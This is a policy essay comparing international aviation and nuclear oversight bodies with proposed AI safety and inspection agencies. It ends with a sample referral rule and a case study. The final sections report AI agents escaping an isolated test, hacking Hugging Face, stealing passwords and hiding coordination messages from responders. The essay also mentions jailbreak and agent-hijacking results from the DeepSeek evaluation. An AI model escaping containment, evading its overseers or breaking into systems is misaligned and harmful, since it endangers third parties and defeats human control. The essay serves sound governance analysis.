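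The controller, who had fled to Poland, gave investigators his account and recordings. Their updated report concluded that senior Belarusian officials were behind the diversion. In July 2022 the Council condemned Belarus for unlawful interference with a civil aircraft. In this case, "security" meant what it means in the AI debate, because ICAO was deciding whether a member state was the offender.

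Belarus rejected the accusation but remained a member of ICAO. Other governments had already imposed the worst penalties. The European Union closed its airspace and airports to Belarusian airlines less than two weeks after the diversion, long before ICAO had found anyone responsible. A Belarusian official deciding whether to cooperate with the inquiry therefore had little left to protect by doing so. The case shows that suspicion can block an investigation of an attack, but it offers little evidence that suspicion also harmed routine safety work. Neither audit programme visited Belarus between 2022 and 2024, but each visited fewer than half of ICAO's members in that period.

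### Ruling on flight MH17

The shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 killed 298 people and led to separate safety and criminal investigations. Ukraine asked the Dutch Safety Board to lead the safety investigation under Annex 13, in which Russia took part. In October 2015 the Board concluded that a Buk missile had hit the aircraft, but it did not say who had fired it. Prosecutors and police from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine carried out the criminal investigation together and traced the launcher to a Russian military brigade. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder.

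In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council over the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Members had adopted it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Russia took part in the proceedings for more than two years, then withdrew in June 2024, saying that it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025).

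On 12 May 2025 the Council decided that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", in the words of an ICAO statement. It issued its full decision on 30 June. *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025) notes that this was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between states.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September and filed its written argument in June 2026. It argues that the Convention does not apply during armed conflict, and that if it does, the Council mishandled the evidence (ASIL, the American Society of International Law, summarises the grounds). TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* reports a foreign ministry spokeswoman's complaints that Council members were government representatives, not independent judges, and that they had merely approved an investigation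 by hostile countries. Whatever the merits of Russia's case, the first complaint is accurate, since the Council's members are states with diplomatic interests in the outcome.

The appeal also reveals a gap in Annex 13, which protects interviews and recordings much better than it protects conclusions. Foysal notes that Russia objects to the weight the Council gave to the criminal investigation and the Dutch Safety Board's report. The Board had avoided assigning blame, but its published conclusions still helped the Council to do so. A government that helps establish how an aircraft was destroyed can reasonably expect that other governments may use the findings against it. An AI safety agency would have the same difficulty if it published an account of how an AI agent had escaped and a victim's government used that account to demand compensation.

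### What did the ruling cost?

Russia lost its seat on the Council in October 2022, more than two years before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have been the cause. More likely causes are the invasion and Russia's decision to keep hundreds of leased aircraft that their foreign owners wanted back. In *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*, Ryan reported that Russia tried to return in September 2025 and received 87 votes, six short of the 93 it needed. It had also fallen six votes short in 2022, so the 2025 vote gives no sign that the ruling turned many governments against Russia.

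In November 2026 members elected four additional states to an enlarged Council of 40, and Russia did not stand. UNN's *Ukraine and its partners applied pressure* reported that Ukraine's government attributed Russia's decision to pressure from itself and its partners. RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026) reported that Russia nevertheless said it hoped the enlargement would make the Council more effective, which suggests that it was not preparing to leave ICAO.

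Russia also kept taking part in some safety work while the MH17 case was pending. In December 2024 an Azerbaijani airliner was damaged over southern Russia and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. Kazakhstan led an Annex 13 investigation, which Russian specialists joined. Brazilian experts read the flight recorders, which made it harder for any of the three countries to hide or alter the evidence. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Russia's participation shows that it had not abandoned the system, though it doesn't prove that Russia was candid.

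Russia's record with ICAO's safety auditors is less encouraging. Russia supplied evidence for an off-site review in 2022, but it was one of that year's first reviews and may have happened before the invasion. At the end of 2024, Russia was one of six states with an unresolved serious safety concern. Ukraine accuses it of flying aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates and interfering with satellite navigation (Russia denies the interference). These problems began well before the Council ruled on MH17, and the war and Western sanctions on aircraft parts explain them better than anger at ICAO does.

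### Why has the arrangement lasted?

One explanation is that countries depend on one another's airspace and airports. An international airline needs permission to fly over and land in other countries, and those countries want to know that the airline's government supervises it properly. The Chicago Convention requires members to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if they meet its minimum standards. Leaving ICAO would put these benefits at risk. Even Russia and Belarus, which sanctions have shut out of much of the world's airspace, still have flights to Turkey, China and the Gulf.

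ICAO also helps governments directly. It uses its audits to decide where to send assistance, and offers support to states that have trouble correcting security weaknesses, as ICAO's *The Second Cycle of USAP Audits* describes. ICAO believes that its safety audits contributed to the fall in fatal accidents since 1999, because there have been fewer than earlier accident rates would have produced. This comparison can't separate the effect of the audits from that of better aircraft and training, but governments may value the audits even if nobody can measure their effect.

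Another explanation is that ICAO leaves enforcement to its members. When Thailand's airlines lost routes, the decisions came from Japan, South Korea and the United States, and Thailand could still ask ICAO for help. This probably protects ICAO from some resentment. But it doesn't reduce the loss *L* for a country with poor results, since an airline suffers just as much from a foreign ban as it would from an ICAO fine, so leaving enforcement to states can't by itself explain why governments let the auditors in.

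The absence of secret programmes is probably more important. ICAO's auditors inspect regulators, airlines and public airports, and the Convention excludes military aircraft, so a government can let foreigners inspect all of these without revealing a weapon. Cooperation was much worse when soldiers or security services were involved. The Soviet Union hid flight recorders, Iran delayed reading the recorders it held, Belarus did not produce the air traffic controller, and Russia walked out of the MH17 proceedings. ICAO has survived these disputes partly because they are rare. The Council first ruled on the merits of one more than 80 years after the Convention was signed.

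AI partly meets the first of these conditions. A company that sells access to its models abroad needs foreign governments to trust it, much as an airline does. If large markets admitted only models from countries with competent regulators, other governments would have reason to accept audits of their regulators. But a government can train a model at home and use it for espionage or cyberattacks without anyone recognising a certificate, whereas an airliner has to land in other countries to serve them. Countries could easily copy ICAO's reliance on national enforcement, though a developer would still fear losing its markets.

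AI does not share the third condition. A treaty that limited training runs would require inspectors to search for projects that governments wanted to hide. Excluding military work, as the Chicago Convention does, would also be difficult, because the same model can write commercial software and help plan an attack, and the same data centre can serve a bank and an intelligence agency. ICAO is therefore a good precedent for auditing how national AI regulators supervise companies and for checking how well developers guard their models, but a much weaker one for an agency that has to look for hidden training runs.

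## Is the conflict already visible among AI institutions?

No international agency searches for hidden training runs yet, but national institutes already test AI models for both misuse and accidents. Since 2025 the British and American institutes have moved closer to their governments' security work. If suspicion reduces cooperation, developers should have become less willing to show these institutes their models, and foreign governments less willing to exchange technical information with them. There is little sign that developers have become less willing. The effect on foreign governments is harder to judge, because the United States and China exchanged so little before.

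### New names in London and Washington

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its original remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the complete loss of control over AI. Its staff test advanced models, sometimes before release, but only with the developers' permission. In February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

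The institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the defence partnership as a turn toward military and intelligence uses of AI, which it considers risky in themselves.

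In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, all of which involve people misusing AI. But in a written statement the same day (Parallel Parliament, 2025), he warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them. Loss of control therefore remained part of its work. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control.

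The change didn't drive away Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. In the British technology ministry's press release announcing the new name (DSIT, 2025), the company promised to keep working closely with the institute. But the institute cannot fine a developer or accuse it of breaking a treaty, so Anthropic had much less to fear from the institute than it would from an international inspectorate.

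The American AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was already leading a task force on national security risks in 2024, with members from the defence department and other agencies. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and did not include loss of control among his examples. CAISI would also study foreign influence through adversaries' AI and oppose burdensome regulation abroad.

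Much of the technical work continued. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would still write guidance and test models for safety. MacKenzie, the spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates for AI safeguards, described the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the core mission continuing under a new name.

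These changes are weak evidence about the effect of an institute's name, because the politics changed at the same time. The Trump administration had taken office in January 2025 wanting less regulation and more competition with China, and would presumably have given the institute similar orders under its old name. Britain had just published a plan to attract AI companies.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

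CAISI's work on a Chinese developer is a better test, because the centre also helps American developers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. In September CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because the company publishes its models' weights.

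The table lists the main results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The last column is an interpretation.

| What CAISI measured | Result | Main use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Security and commerce |
| Agents that followed an attacker's instructions | DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely to do so than American frontier models | Safety and security |
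| Openly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for the American models | Safety and security |
| Inaccurate narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many | Security |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best | Commerce |

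DeepSeek's engineers could learn from the second and third results. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. But CAISI had handled a similar problem in an American product differently. According to OpenAI, the centre's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and combined them with a hijacking technique in an attack that worked about half the time. They told the company, which fixed the flaws within one business day, and the public heard about it afterwards. NIST didn't mention any contact with DeepSeek before publication.

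The difference has causes besides hostility. OpenAI had invited the testers and could fix its product for every user at once. DeepSeek cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so those users needed a public warning. Still, Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed American AI dominated. A Chinese official would have had trouble seeing this as technical help.

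The cost comparison also has nothing to do with preventing accidents or misuse. CAISI is the American industry's main government contact for testing, and part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. This is closer to the conflict in the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and judged the nuclear industry, than to a clash between safety and security. Even if every measurement was correct, a foreign reader would have reason to suspect the choice of tests, and outsiders can't rerun the private ones.

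The evaluation seems to have had little effect on technical exchange. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have replied publicly. About two months later, DeepSeek released the weights of another model, V3.2, which CAISI could test in the same way. The American and Chinese governments had little official exchange to lose, having held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Chinese developers may have become more reluctant to discuss failures with American scientists in private, but there is no good evidence either way.

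### The American centre goes quiet

By late 2026, the centre's independence had become a concern in the United States. The administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

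Meanwhile, the White House was taking more control. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the change on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Trump had also just put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

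Critics told Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. The centre's silence about its results clearly harms the safety mission, because other developers can't learn from results they never see. But it isn't clear that the shift toward security caused the silence, since the centre had also lost staff and one director had been fired within days of being hired.

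### A network without China

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Commission, Japan and Kenya, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In their mission statement, the members describe themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They don't inspect one another or enforce rules.

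In their first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model for general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in different languages. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, with one part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud and the other on cybersecurity, so the institutes worked on accidents and misuse together. The institutes wanted to improve the tests, and a disagreement over how many attempts to give a model poses little threat to a developer.

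The members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. This name change also removed the word "safety". UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes how the members still met in Seoul and published a list of good practices. The American centre took part, and NIST lists this work and a joint project with the British institute alongside the DeepSeek evaluation, so judging a rival's models evidently did not stop the centre from cooperating with allies.

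UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the network's ten members at the renaming, and China is not among them. China had been absent since the network's founding, before either institute changed its name, so the turn toward security cannot have caused its absence. China also had no single equivalent institute when the network was founded. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and research institutes formed an association to fill this role. The security turn could make it harder for that association to join, but this is conjecture, and rivalry between the governments might have kept it out anyway.

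American and Chinese scientists both sit on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. They publish an annual report summarising existing research on the risks and benefits of non-military AI. They have no power to test a model, enter a data centre or demand a company's records, so they can learn about an accident only if somebody has disclosed it.

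In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Leaving inspectors out of a body therefore does not guarantee that the United States will support it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States was more willing to talk to China directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first of the new AI talks in September 2026. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that they met as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. After their summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents.

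The agreement was vague. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" could be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

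In November Bessent said that the United States and China would be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected them to exchange good practices for testing models before release and keeping humans in command. Exchanging testing methods is safety work. A warning could serve both safety and security, because it could help to stop an escaped agent and also assure the other government that the agent's break-in wasn't an attack. Handing over the agent's logs as proof would be harder, since they might reveal how the company that made it builds its agents. If an American agent had broken into a Chinese network, the logs might also show which weaknesses it had found there, and a Chinese official might wonder who else had seen the logs.

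Safety and security therefore share a track in these talks. The governments instead separate civilian from military matters, though not strictly. Defence officials from both countries met separately on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. But Bessent, who leads the civilian dialogue, also announced the main military result of the leaders' next meeting. He said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

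Either track could fail for political reasons. China suspended a military hotline in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore it only in November 2023. A channel that grew out of trade talks might suffer in a dispute over chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still met three days later. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

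The day after the meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American companies had to keep their lead. Talks can evidently survive accusations and sanctions, but they have not yet shown that either government will admit an embarrassing accident, since neither is known to have used the channel to report one. The two governments had planned the next round for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China still wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI.

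### Companies have secrets from one another

An American official can pass on a warning only if a company has given the government the facts. Private AI companies hold much of the information about new models, and governments may learn of an accident only after the company has decided what to tell them. IAEA inspections, by contrast, depend mainly on what governments declare and allow.

Developers worry about more than foreign inspectors. A full account of how an agent escaped might show rivals how the company trains and supervises its systems. It could also lead to a lawsuit, a lost contract or a new regulation. All of these add to the loss *L* in the reporting model. A rule that keeps safety reports from security inspectors would reduce only part of *L*, and would be of little use if a competitor could read the same report.

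The nuclear operators' association WANO may be harder to copy in AI because the leading developers compete directly. Many WANO members sell electricity in different countries and don't compete for customers, so one operator loses little by showing another how its control room works. AI developers might prefer reviewers from a government institute to reviewers from a rival. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press, though it may also hope that federal testing will replace stricter rules.

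Companies can also choose how much outsiders see. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluation firms, but they can limit those firms' access or stop using them. This makes it hard to measure how suspicion affects what companies disclose. If a developer withholds an incident, outsiders usually can't tell that there was anything to report, let alone whether the developer feared a security agency, a regulator or a competitor.

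A Chinese developer would have further reasons not to confide in the American centre. The Commerce Department houses the centre and also decides which chips China may buy. When the department reorganised the centre, NIST (2025) announced that the centre would regularly collaborate with the department's other bureaus.

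## How could the missions be kept from harming each other?

If one international agency had both missions, every developer would have to trust it in the way a Chinese company would have to trust the American testing centre before confiding in it. The agency's founders could earn some of that trust by deciding in advance who runs and pays for each mission, who tests the models, what people may do with a safety report, which facts safety staff must pass to inspectors, and when enforcement starts.

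### Separate heads and budgets

A director responsible only for safety can speak about a country's safety without seeming to comment on its guilt. Mohamed ElBaradei couldn't do this in 2008, when he defended a power-plant study for Syria while his inspectors were investigating Syria. The separation works only if the head of inspections cannot hire, promote or dismiss safety staff. A fixed term would also make it harder for a government to remove a safety director whose reviews it disliked.

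The safety mission needs its own income too. Otherwise it may be easier to cut than inspections that a treaty requires, as at the IAEA. Governments could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of compulsory dues for safety. But the two budgets would then rise and fall together, so a government that wanted more inspections would also have to pay for more safety work, whether or not anyone needed it.

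Giving each mission its own head offers little protection if staff move between the missions. A reviewer who spends March in a developer's laboratory and joins the inspectorate in September takes what she learned as a guest with her. The agency could require a two-year gap between the jobs, though it would then lose the use of some people whose skills are very scarce.

Separation can also slow the sharing of information in an emergency, as it did with radiation data after the Fukushima accident. Two directors would need to agree in advance on how to handle emergencies.

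### Limits on the use of safety reports

NASA protects pilots who report safety problems mainly by removing their names. Removing names would work less well in AI because only a few companies train the most capable models. If a report described agents escaping from a difficult hacking test, readers could narrow the source to two or three companies. Developers would instead have to rely on limits on how readers may use a report.

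The simplest limit is that nobody may use a report as evidence against the party that filed it. Evidence that inspectors find because of the report is harder to handle. American courts have dealt with this problem since 1972, when the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors who compel someone to testify under immunity must prove, if they charge that person, that their evidence came from an independent source. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on television in 1987 under such immunity. Prosecutors had sealed their evidence beforehand to show that they hadn't relied on his testimony, and a jury convicted him on three counts. An appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990, largely because the broadcast might have influenced witnesses, and the prosecutor dropped the case the next year.

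An AI agency could give developers who report to it too little protection or too much. If inspectors could use a report to decide where to look, the promise of protection would be nearly worthless. If inspectors had to prove that they had obtained every piece of evidence independently of the report, a guilty developer could report everything it had ever done and then claim that the whole investigation came from its report.

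A reasonable compromise would bar inspectors from reading a developer's accident report but let them investigate the accident itself, using their own powers to demand the developer's original logs. Before opening an investigation, they would deposit a dated record of what they already knew with an official outside both missions. If a developer reported an accident in March and inspectors arrived in April, that official could check whether the inspectors had an earlier source, without revealing who it was.

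These limits bind only the people who accept them. An agency can discipline its own staff, but a national prosecutor or a victim's lawyer may still ask a court for the developer's copy of the report. The treaty would therefore have to require members to protect safety reports under their own laws.

### A laboratory that accuses no one

A shared laboratory would save scarce staff. It could also establish technical facts without starting a case, as OPCW laboratories did when they identified tear gas in samples from Ukraine.

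AI makes this neutrality harder to keep. If a treaty bans models above a certain level of hacking ability, the laboratory in effect accuses someone of a violation when it reports a test score above that level, even if it reports only the number. Its list of recent clients can also be revealing. Once the laboratory has tested a model for the safety agency, inspectors will want the results. The agencies could agree that results belong to whoever ordered the test, but then neither agency might have all the results.

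A laboratory's analysis also depends on the information it receives. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period included the attack, but not the warning signs that OpenAI staff had seen since May. If developers can set such limits, a shared laboratory should at least be able to publish a list of what it asked for and did not get.

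The laboratory would also need its own computers and models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data in-house. A laboratory that rented models from the developers it studied could be blocked in the same way, and would also reveal its evidence to them.

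### Safety first, enforcement later

Governments could also begin with safety cooperation and leave inspections for later. Three American state lawmakers proposed something similar in September 2026, when they asked the leading developers to negotiate a safety pact among themselves and let third parties verify it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, though they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action.

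Starting this way would be faster, but developers would still worry that inspectors might one day read the old files. The founding treaty could forbid this, but governments could later amend it. Deleting developers' names from the files would be safer, because no later government could restore them. But it would make the files less useful, because safety staff could no longer see when the same developer had reported the same failure repeatedly.

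Sharing incident reports with every country would also reduce the bargaining power of governments that want limits on AI. Before the agency exists, they can refuse to share reports with countries that reject inspectors. Once everyone receives the reports, a reluctant government has less reason to accept anything more. The founders could set a date for a vote on inspections, but they couldn't guarantee the result.

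Even if the agency's inspectors start late, developers would face some enforcement in the meantime. A law California passed in 2025 requires large developers to notify the state of safety incidents, according to Jacobs in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. An international safety body would therefore be requesting reports from companies that could already face action from prosecutors.

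### When must safety staff tell inspectors?

The hardest problem is what to do when safety staff discover a forbidden programme. Suppose a developer invites foreign reviewers to examine a monitoring fault, and they notice a training run several times larger than the treaty allows. If they keep quiet and the truth comes out a year later, every government that obeyed the limit will ask how long the agency knew, and some will probably leave. A government might even hide a forbidden project by reporting it to the safety agency as an accident and then claiming confidentiality.

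But if staff must pass on anything that might indicate a violation, they will have to pass on most serious accidents, because an AI agent that accidentally breaks into a foreign network, for example, looks like a weapon until somebody explains what happened.

The reporting model gives a rough estimate of the harm a wide exception would do. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year and ten of them involve a forbidden programme. As before, a developer loses 100 if its report reaches the enforcers, the help is worth between 0 and 50, and nobody discovers a concealed incident. Under a narrow exception, the enforcers receive 1 per cent of the reports about honest accidents and half of those about violations. Under a wide exception, they receive 30 per cent and 90 per cent.

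Under the narrow rule, 98 per cent of the developers with honest accidents report them (about 970 reports), compared with 40 per cent under the wide rule (about 400). No violators report under either rule, because they expect reporting to lose them 50 under the narrow rule and 90 under the wide one, and the help is never worth more than 50. The wide rule therefore produces about 570 fewer accident reports without catching any violators.

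This result is too simple. A developer that inspectors quickly clear would lose much less than 100, so a wide rule would deter fewer honest reports than the model predicts. Evidence of violations can also reach safety staff by mistake, for example if an engineer attaches a log without realising what it proves. Still, people who knowingly break a treaty are unlikely to confess to a safety agency, so an exception should be designed for evidence that staff come across rather than for confessions.

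### A sample referral rule

ICAO's referral rule sets a low threshold for accident investigators, who need only suspect an unlawful act. This works in aviation partly because the suspect is usually a hijacker or a bomber, not the airline supplying the evidence. In AI, the developer that files the report may be the suspect, so the threshold has to be higher. The following draft is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

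1. Safety staff may not give inspectors a safety report, or anything they learn in a peer review, except under this rule.
2. Safety staff who find clear evidence of a listed violation must send it to a referral panel within 24 hours. The listed violations are an undeclared training run above the treaty's limit, an order to attack someone with an AI system, and deliberate concealment of either.
3. Evidence is clear if qualified experts can find no plausible innocent explanation for it.
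4. The panel has three members, who work for neither mission and whom both directors must accept. It decides within 72 hours.
5. If the evidence is clear, the panel gives inspectors the party's name, the place, the date and the listed violation, but not the report. It tells the party at the same time, unless the party could use the warning to destroy evidence.
6. If the evidence is unclear, the panel may ask the party for specific records. The party has seven days to answer.
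7. If people or computer systems are still in danger, safety staff must warn those at risk immediately. They may share the technical details that the recipients need to protect themselves.
8. Inspectors may investigate the same event with evidence from other sources.

The panel decides because the head of safety would be tempted to keep too much and the head of inspections to take too much. The deadlines are guesses, and a real agency would have to adjust them.

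#### A clear accident

During a declared test, an AI agent finds a flaw in the developer's network and sends messages to an outside website. The developer's staff stop the agent within the hour and report the incident. None of the events on the list has happened, so the report stays with the safety staff, who warn the maker of the faulty software.

The result would be the same if the agent had shut down a hospital's computers, because the rule depends on what people intended, not on how much harm they caused. The government of the hospital's country may find this very hard to accept. NASA's scheme avoids this problem only because it excludes accidents.

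#### A clear violation

The reviewers investigating a monitoring fault find records of an undeclared training run five times over the limit. They send the records to the panel, which gives inspectors the name, place and date. The inspectors must then obtain their own evidence.

The rule works here, but the government will accuse the reviewers of spying, and other governments may become more careful about whom they invite. The rule will also mostly catch careless violators, because a developer that understood it would have kept the reviewers away from those records.

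#### An unclear case

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its agents broke into a foreign health ministry's database during training and copied some files. The developer calls this an accident, but two days of logs are missing, and it also works for its own country's armed forces. The case is plausible because the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

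The panel can't call this clear evidence, so it asks for the missing logs and the instructions the agents received. If these show an ordinary training task, the inquiry ends. If the developer refuses because the logs would reveal trade secrets, the draft includes no next step, which is a serious flaw.

One fix is to let the panel tell inspectors only that the developer has declined to supply records about an event on a certain date. The panel should first offer to read the logs on the developer's premises, so that a company with real secrets has an alternative. Inspectors would still have only a hint, but they could use their own powers to follow it up.

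Safety staff have to warn the ministry if its systems are still at risk. The ministry will probably work out who broke in, and it can tell anyone it likes, including the inspectors. So when an incident has a victim outside the company, a firewall can protect the developer's explanation much better than the developer's identity.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, was an unclear case. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but some got out, reached the internet and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems and copied passwords, source code and some internal data.

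Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous agents but said that the company did not know which model had powered them. The company had also informed law enforcement. The attackers could have been criminals, a foreign intelligence service or agents that nobody had told to attack. The stolen passwords and code would have been useful to all three. Hugging Face's records showed what the agents had done, but only the developer had records of the task they had been given.

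OpenAI didn't realise it was that developer. According to a technical report by OpenAI, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led its security staff to the agents. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords after the break-in, and had seen traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its role in a post on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

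California's complaint gives an account less flattering to OpenAI, saying the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. The difference would matter to an agency that offered leniency to developers who come forward first.

The delay had begun much earlier. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone reported that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, others found and repaired a piece of shared software that agents had taken over, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of that response did not know the agents had been leaving messages for one another.

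### What disclosure cost OpenAI

OpenAI told law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Fifteen states soon demanded transparency and accountability from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August, and California followed in September.

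On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned behaviour by the company's models, with six initial reports. Two months later, California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance, seeking civil penalties and a court order to stop such conduct. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the suit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents it had revealed voluntarily. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major developer had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

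OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which was more than it had disclosed publicly. The state then published the figure in its complaint and used it against the company. Other developers have probably noticed, and may tell regulators less as a result.

But OpenAI was also faulted for saying too little. The state complained that OpenAI had answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that "detailed questions" about further attacks remained unanswered. In the reporting model, OpenAI faced both a high loss from reporting (*L*) and a high penalty for concealment (*P*).

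In the Hugging Face case, the chance of discovery (*d*) was also high, because the victim already had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Many of the 80 other incidents may never have affected anyone outside the developer, so *d* was probably much lower for them. These are the incidents that a safety agency most needs developers to report voluntarily.

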